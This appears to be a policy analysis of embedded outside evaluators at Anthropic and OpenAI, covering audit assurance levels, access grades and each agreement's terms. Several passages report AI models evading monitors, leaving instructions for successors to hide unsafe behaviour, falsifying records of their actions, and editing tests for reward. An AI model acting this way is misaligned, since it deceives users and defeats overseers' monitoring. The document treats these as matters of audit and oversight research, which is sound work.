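| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with its chain of thought; some documents and interviews | Tests of this system found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
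| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of models' workings; samples of logs; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
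| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is complying, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. AAL-3 assumes only that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. It also bars the audited company from paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues had arms control in mind for AAL-4, which might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

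They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They wanted AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

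METR's employee-like access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. It is some way from AAL-3, which requires more than one auditor and authority over everything the company does. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

### One claim at four levels

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the four claims in Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This claim is hard to audit because it covers every model and every session, and because a successful attempt might leave no record.

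An AAL-1 auditor could spend three weeks putting one model in situations where it has a reason to disable its monitoring, and then read its chain of thought. If the model made no attempt in those tests, the auditor could report that. This would be useful, though the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test. But the company's statement is about what its models have already done, and the auditor would have only the company's written assurance of that.

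At AAL-2, the auditor could examine past events through samples of logs, incident records and interviews, but even a large sample could miss many attempts. If staff had run 10 million sessions with internal models, the auditor might examine 10,000 of them at random and find no attempt. A random sample of *n* with no cases gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*, here 3 in 10,000, so as many as 3,000 attempts could remain among the 10 million sessions. The auditor could do better by starting with the sessions the company's monitoring had flagged, but the result would then depend on that monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exploit, found by METR and Redwood, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting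 its production safeguards.

At AAL-3, auditors would monitor every model continuously, study its internal workings, and be able to investigate anything odd. They could report how many attempts to disable monitoring they had detected since they arrived, and what became of each. For earlier periods, they would depend on whatever logs the company had kept. Tampering with the monitoring remains possible at this level, which is a particular problem when checking the company's claim that its models have not tried to disable it. Brundage and colleagues mostly worry about a company deceiving its auditor, but here the model might be deceiving the auditor.

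AAL-4 would make it very hard for a company or a model to alter the records without leaving a trace. The records might still not be enough to establish whether a model attempted subversion, because that depends on what the model was aiming at, and a model that doesn't write down its reasoning may leave only ambiguous actions. An honest auditor could say at most that they found no attempt of any kind they know how to recognise. This is probably why Apollo is also assessing whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

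### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic repeated Amodei's banking comparison when it gave METR access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The other common comparison is with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at power plants. These comparisons partly fit AI. This kind of supervision is expensive, so it makes sense where accidents would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, and eight bank holding companies receive the fullest supervision from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Only about three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI.

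A regulator assigns its own staff to a plant or bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. The difference in funding is less clear. In industries like finance, regulated companies usually fund the regulator, but through compulsory fees that don't depend on whether they like its findings. METR relies on donations, so its funding may be more independent of the companies it evaluates than a regulator's is, though its donors could stop giving.

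Rotation is a defence against capture, which happens when supervisors come to share the outlook of the people they supervise or start hoping for a job with them. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision* summarises Peter Wills's work on supervising AI developers, which draws several remedies from existing practice. Supervisors move to a different institution at least every five years, wait several years before working for one they supervised, and examine the same question at several companies at once. METR did something like the last of these in its Frontier Risk Report, but an organisation of its size would struggle to rotate specialists. Even large agencies find it hard to guard against capture. A 2019 US Government Accountability Office report on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which stations examiners inside banks, is subtitled "OCC Could Better Address Risk of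 Regulatory Capture".

The biggest gap is in legal powers. Nuclear and bank supervisors can demand nearly any document, sit in on internal meetings, question staff and penalise a company. They can also require employees to discuss business only through channels that the supervisor can later read. Wills would like AI supervisors to be able to delay, modify or undo the release of a model. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can make requests, publish an unfavourable report or leave. Publication may be a strong threat to a company trying to reassure investors, but it is weaker than a fine or an order to stop.

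Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, also objects that the comparison with bank supervision works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and METR has six people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. But a larger team would still depend on the company, since bank supervisors can't read everything either and work largely from information the bank has selected and organised.

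Nuclear and bank supervisors work with agreed measures, such as the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. According to the essay, this makes flexible supervision more suitable than fixed rules. It also makes it harder for auditors to fail a company. Supervision can miss things even when agreed measures exist. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that bank supervisors had watched each institution closely but overlooked the risks that arose between them, which led to today's stress tests.

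### The case against embedding

Having evaluators work on site is currently one of the safer ways to protect an AI company's secrets. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, which is reasonable because METR works with several competing companies. In the pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two outside researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a separate "clean team" reads the confidential files and takes no part in decisions that the information could distort. Software that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other would be better, but trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have covered only small systems that were not in real use.

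Strict secrecy can also limit what evaluators learn, because employees who are afraid to speak to them tell them much less. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

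Embedding also takes staff time, because engineers have to explain systems and find documents. A few million dollars a year is not much for a company of this size, but its best researchers' attention is scarce. Companies that accept auditors spend this time and money while less careful competitors do not. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason for wide participation. Bank supervisors do have a motive to keep their requests modest, because they need the bank's cooperation the following month.

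The most serious objection is false reassurance. Krell expects six people who receive as many documents as an employee to spend most of their time keeping up, and calls the conclusions of such audits "sampling error dressed up as assurance". In 2023, Apollo Research listed false confidence among the limits of auditing, along with the risks that companies use audits to look safe and optimise their models to pass them. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with a public that takes a clean audit to mean there is no fraud. Their experience suggests that stating the assurance level and listing what the auditor did not examine, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, will help careful readers more than people who see only a headline.

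The evaluators may also become too friendly with their hosts. Leicht thinks the danger is greatest now, while companies still choose whether to admit evaluators, and that it would shrink if the government required companies to admit them. He concedes that some social capture would remain and that the government would need to oversee the evaluators. The best reply to the whole objection is probably that the alternative is a company's own unchecked assurance. A small team that reports clearly on a narrow question improves on that, provided nobody presents its work as an audit of the company.

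The industry's position before the summer of 2026 was more cautious. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Its report lists three roles for outside assessors. They can confirm the company's results, for example by checking that a biology test measures the steps that make a weapon difficult to build. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods. They can also supply expertise that the company lacks. The forum has a strong case for internal teams, because they know their systems far better than a visitor can and few outside organisations can do rigorous work securely.

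Brundage and colleagues agree with the forum that auditing doesn't replace internal safety work, but they disagree about who sets the boundaries. In the forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and assessors receive only the minimum information necessary. This suits a test with a fixed question much better than an investigation, because the company would have to decide in advance which information the investigators will need.

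## The terms of embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their autumn arrangements as embedding. Anthropic gave METR general access to its internal systems and listed what METR may not see, whereas OpenAI mostly listed what each of its four assessors may see and requires them to ask for anything else. This difference matters most for problems that nobody expected, because an evaluator can hardly ask for a document without some reason to think it exists.

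### Grades of access

A company can be generous with one kind of access and sparing with another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things: what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. (The AAL scale of Brundage and colleagues has a similar name, but it grades a whole audit.)

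| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them, for example | When this might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, earlier checkpoints or a version trained without refusals | A list of safeguards; yes-or-no statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
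| AL2 | Grey-box: also read the probabilities behind each word, see the scores of safety filters, and retrain the model on their own data | Test methods and sample sizes; how well the filters perform | A release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: also read and change the model's internal states, and examine the safety filters separately | Full internal test reports; red-teaming transcripts; the make-up of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

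Each increase in access lets evaluators find things they would otherwise miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only read its answers would need tens of thousands of tries to measure that rate. One who can also see the probability of each word may be able to estimate it from far fewer. Evaluators who can change a model's internal states sometimes find behaviour that prompts alone don't reveal.

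Evaluators can't make up for lacking one kind of access by getting more of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by sending prompts, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Extra documents don't help much if evaluators have no time to read them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

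Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of a single model's dangerous abilities and matched them to the Code's three standards of "appropriate" access, so the levels leave out much of what embedding adds. An employee can search internal messages, ask a colleague a question, or open a file about another project, but an evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and be unable to do any of this. Embedded agreements also need rules on whom the evaluators may talk to, who decides what they study, and who controls the report. Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on these points than on access to the models.

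### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) places SecureBio in the lowest tier and METR in the top tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

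METR's six people can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages staff to do so. An engineer with a concern can apparently raise it directly with METR.

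Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Customer data would be useful for studying misuse, but it belongs partly to other people, and METR mainly studies misalignment. Legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers, could be a bigger obstacle after a serious incident. A company that expects a lawsuit tends to bring in lawyers early, so much of the discussion useful to investigators may be privileged.

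Anthropic withholds the architecture because its evaluators may also work for other companies, as METR does. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason. But the architecture is hard to keep secret from someone who studies the model closely. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size from the probabilities behind its answers. If Anthropic strictly withheld the architecture, METR would probably have less than AL3 access to the models, even though it sees far more of the company than an ordinary AL3 tester would.

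The six also work separately from the rest of METR. They have signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but the team can't ask most of its colleagues for a second opinion on confidential evidence, which is a real drawback in an organisation as small as METR.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up any veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. According to UA.News, the redactable categories are the same three that METR is already barred from seeing. If so, Anthropic could redact little that METR was allowed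 to see.

These terms were better for METR than the ones Anthropic had wanted. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about limits on access and redactions. Anthropic's terms clearly cover the last of these. NDTV mentions no deadline for redactions, and a slow review could make a finding less useful if the model is already in use.

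Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access to judge how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish. Independence includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. By these criteria METR's position is strong, and SecureBio's is weaker because it needs permission to publish. Accenture fits the independence requirement poorly because Anthropic pays it and it was already a commercial partner.

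Anthropic told reporters it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, so the two may be building trust over time. But an evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to be agreeable until it gets them.

The weakest part of METR's position is how easily Anthropic could end it. A month before the agreement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke, at its own discretion, any authority METR had. The agreement answers part of this objection, since Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But NDTV's account describes nothing that would stop Anthropic from withdrawing access altogether. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, and for now METR has to rely on that promise and on the embarrassment that breaking it would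 cause.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Outside researchers had little time at OpenAI before November. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to the magazine Mother Jones. A three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring followed, with two researchers. Apollo's six people over four months amount to roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

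OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for all the engagements on scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but the four agreements differ a good deal. A dash means the table gives no figure.

| Assessor | Subject | People and time | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people, four months | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data; records of training interventions; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports |
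| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | Checkpoints from that run; transcripts of what the model did in training and tests; monitoring records | — |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with chain of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | One report, without results on internal-only models |
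| Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on |

METR's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer setting the scope of an assessment. In October METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at a developer, and according to Mowshowitz it also wanted to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The company acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had envisaged. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which is meant to be broader than the one in the summer, but they have not settled its scope.

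The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part "extremely narrow". The description is fair, but the largest run is a sensible place to look for bad habits that training might teach a model. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models increasingly favour what the grader seems to want, even over users' instructions. METR will learn little from this run about other runs, or about what OpenAI's agents do when staff use them for ordinary work. Apollo's agreement partly fills this gap by covering internal use.

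The depth of access to models is also uneven. The access OpenAI has described for Apollo, METR and Transluce is mostly black-box by the definitions of Charnock and colleagues, who count access to checkpoints and chain of thought as black-box. The accompanying information is much richer, since Apollo is to see training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Only Goodfire's task, analysing the model's internals, obviously requires white-box access, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for that work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and the published terms make it hard to see as an audit.

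Transluce has published the most detailed account of its own terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays for the computing, devices and workspace, but Transluce takes no fee. Its staff can use some of their own tools and tests on the models. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions.

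OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, considers this kind of approval a serious flaw. The practice seems reasonable, since any company would want to vet people before showing them unreleased models. But OpenAI might reject someone for being too critical, and readers would probably learn of that only if the evaluator told them.

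The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger limitation, because much of the argument for embedding evaluators is about risks that arise before release. Transluce will examine one or more such models but leave them out of its public report. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether action was needed.

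Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce access to more models and to information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. That information would move the work closer to an audit of OpenAI's conduct. The details of the second assessment are not final.

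### Speaking to employees

Employees can tell evaluators where to look and which official explanations to distrust, but OpenAI limits Apollo's contact with them. Apollo may talk freely to employees on a list approved by OpenAI. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list.

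Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. This roughly fits OpenAI's descriptions, in which the company promises Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context" but includes no such phrase for METR. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's Slack, its staff messaging system. Slack messages would probably be the best record of what employees were worried about before anyone knew an outsider would ask.

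Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing or outside the agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

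OpenAI has a reasonable motive for some such rule, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and quoting them as fact could be unfair. But a requirement to label their statements as unconfirmed would have dealt with that. The rule could also reveal sources, because an assessor who asks for an attestation has to tell OpenAI what they heard. If only a few approved people could have known it, the company may easily guess who talked.

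OpenAI dismissed three people in October. Two of them blame their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. According to Mowshowitz, all three were safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week Balesni left. Balesni had asked colleagues why the company was negotiating at all when Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three consider the November terms a retreat from that promise and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

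The three are in dispute with their former employer, so they are not neutral, and the public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. The reason may not matter much for the evaluators, because even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees have seen colleagues who helped an outside investigation lose their jobs soon afterwards. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow now has a strong reason to say less. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR like a colleague is easier to follow, though its staff are still subject to the limits on customer, legal and architectural information.

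### Both companies against the Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, before either company had announced terms with METR, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. The conditions are a fairly demanding standard for judging the companies' terms. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the letter, but so did the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, who have an interest in generous terms for evaluators.

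| What the letter asks for | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Mostly met: METR takes no fees, and Anthropic has no veto | Partly met: Transluce is unpaid and controls its report, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations with different expertise, covering the main risks | Not yet met: METR alone has employee-like access; SecureBio and Faculty have less | Partly met: four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
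| Openness about methods, access and findings; redactions only within a time limit; direct contact with the board | Mostly met: METR can describe its access and dispute redactions | Partly met: assessors can describe limits, and Transluce can go to a board committee, but not publish on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Partly met: METR's income doesn't come from Anthropic | Partly met: OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
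| Access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors | Mostly met, with three excluded categories | Not met: selected models, approved employees, no Slack |

These verdicts are rough, particularly on retaliation. The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but neither NDTV's account of Anthropic's terms nor Transluce's list of its own terms includes such protection. The letter's condition also covers only evaluators, not employees who lose their jobs after talking to them. Yet the letter asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which is hard to have if the staff are afraid.

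Anthropic also falls short of the letter on access, because it withholds information about model architecture. The letter accepts exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but model architecture is Anthropic's own. Under the letter, evaluators would see such secrets, which would be redacted only from the published report. Anthropic's approach protects its secrets better, but METR will have to judge whether the missing information affects its conclusions.

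OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of organisations, having brought in four at once that can in principle disagree with one another. But the letter calls for coverage of the main areas of risk, and none of the four covers biological weapons or hacking at OpenAI. Anthropic at least has SecureBio reviewing biological and chemical weapons, though without the right to publish freely. Neither company comes close to the letter's proposal that several specialist organisations each have employee-like access.

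The terms for the four assessors are still better than OpenAI's recent practice. After the monitoring test in the summer, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo and Transluce, by contrast, can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal.

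### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's account

Critics compare OpenAI's terms with Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Transluce, which had recently partnered with OpenAI, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is perhaps more important than the level of access. Checking this was an embedded evaluator's first job in Amodei's plan, which Altman endorsed. The November assessments can show the public whether OpenAI's models misbehave in certain ways and whether some of its tests would detect this, but they are not designed to find out whether managers skipped a required test before a release. An assessor might discover this by accident, but would need evidence other than an employee's word to publish it.

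OpenAI has not accepted that it broke a promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and had chosen those most important for assessing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. The company also said there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

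The argument about standards is only partly convincing. No regulator or agreed body has set binding terms, and OpenAI could fairly say that the Forum's letter represents only one side. But the letter was two months old by then, and Transluce will report its conditions under the Forum's AEF-1 standard. OpenAI could also have looked at the terms Anthropic published the month before. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI began with pilots, but it doesn't explain the list of approved employees or the lack of Slack access.

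A gradual start is easier to defend. OpenAI had reason to be careful about leaks, and it had never had so many outsiders in the building for so long. Calvin and Mowshowitz both consider the four projects worthwhile, especially as a bridge to something broader. The planned second Transluce assessment and the unsettled METR one will be a reasonable test of whether the November terms were a cautious start. If OpenAI repeats those terms in 2027 instead of widening the scope of both assessments, the critics who spoke of a retreat will have been right.

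ITPro reports that OpenAI has presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is probably accurate. The accord's other signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites public statements by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as encouraging signs that companies want evaluators inside. If OpenAI's reading of the accord is correct, a company could keep its commitment with short assessments of selected models and a list of approved employees, without offering what Anthropic has offered METR.

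## How evaluators test safety claims and investigate incidents

Evaluators usually look for evidence that a company's claims about its models are wrong. Apollo is doing this at OpenAI, and METR has done it with Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. After an accident, evaluators try to explain what happened from the records. Both depend on what the company hands over, but investigating an accident is harder because nobody has laid out an argument in advance and the records may be incomplete.

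### From a claim to a verdict

Mowshowitz quotes the four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo is to assess. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on it. Before asking for anything, an evaluator has to work out what would show a claim to be false. The table lists the four claims, and its other columns suggest what an evaluator could reasonably look for.

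| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence to ask for | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training episodes in which a model earned more reward by deceiving or evading checks | Training data; transcripts with the reward for each; records of how OpenAI intervened | Put successive checkpoints in the same situation and see whether the behaviour grows |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | One case that the evaluator can reproduce | OpenAI's full test results | New scenarios in which a model gains something by disabling a control |
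| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One genuine attempt, successful or not | Logs of staff use; behaviour the monitors flagged | Search a sample of sessions that the monitors did not flag |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An attempt that leaves no sign in the model's written reasoning | The monitoring systems and their error rates | Tell a model to sabotage a task in secret and see whether the monitors notice |

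The claims about training, testing and internal use are all claims that something did not happen. One clear case refutes such a claim, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence for it unless the search was thorough. Testing the claim about detectable reasoning instead requires someone to make a model misbehave. In a similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

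An evaluator also has to settle what "subversion" covers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. If both count as subversion, OpenAI's models have attempted it in training and in testing, and the claims can hold only for particular models over particular periods. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and evaluation periods. Some limit is unavoidable, since six people can't examine everything OpenAI has ever trained. But a company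 and its evaluator could also narrow a claim until it is true but uninformative, so readers should check a claim's scope before relying on the verdict.

The most useful evidence for the claim about training is the training record. If a model earns a point whenever a program passes its tests, it can also earn the point by editing the tests. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning and see the reward it received will notice this, and can then question later checkpoints to see whether they do it more often. UA.News reports that Apollo will get the relevant code and, for reinforcement learning runs, the rewards and any available reasoning.

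Apollo Research has argued that "training-run assessments" should be a standard part of AI safety because tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to judge scheming. It also wants evaluators to examine how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer who sees a model deceiving people will naturally train against it, which might remove the deception or only teach the model to deceive less openly. Records of each intervention would at least help evaluators decide where to look for remaining deception.

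The evaluator's own tests need as much scrutiny as the company's. OpenAI advises evaluators to choose a test that suits the kind of claim. To test a claim that safeguards hold, it says, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could make, and report how they attacked, which version of the safeguards they faced and how much effort they put in. The harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, can change the result a good deal, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks. A standard harness is fair for comparing two models but may understate what either can do.

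Every safety test rests on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend theirs, including that they have thought of all the important threats, that a test task is a good stand-in for the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well. Outside evaluators also rely on assumptions. If Apollo tries hard to provoke subversion and fails, the value of that result as evidence depends on whether its scenarios resemble those in which a model would actually attempt subversion, and on whether the model recognised them as tests.

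OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or would threaten security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. In early December 2026, the two organisations publicly disagreed about the audit's scope. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that Alex Meinke, a research lead at Apollo, accused OpenAI of treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and could contact staff.

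Neither of them has named a particular request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge who is right. The disputed stage is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is also the subject of METR's assessment. If Apollo's team could examine only that run, it could say something useful about whether the run rewarded subversion, but very little about how models have behaved when staff used them. Nightingale, the safety research group founded by Sydney Von Arx, wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

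An evaluator can find that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is inconclusive. An inconclusive finding is legitimate when important records are missing. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Readers may therefore get a firm answer on one claim and none on the others, which a headline saying that Apollo had "assessed" OpenAI's models wouldn't show.

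### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic gives METR a longer text, and METR judges both the conclusion of a risk report and the steps that lead to it. METR has now done enough of these reviews to show how they develop.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for duties it might take on later, and released the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR. The argument covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or leaving hidden weaknesses in code. It relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent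 work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

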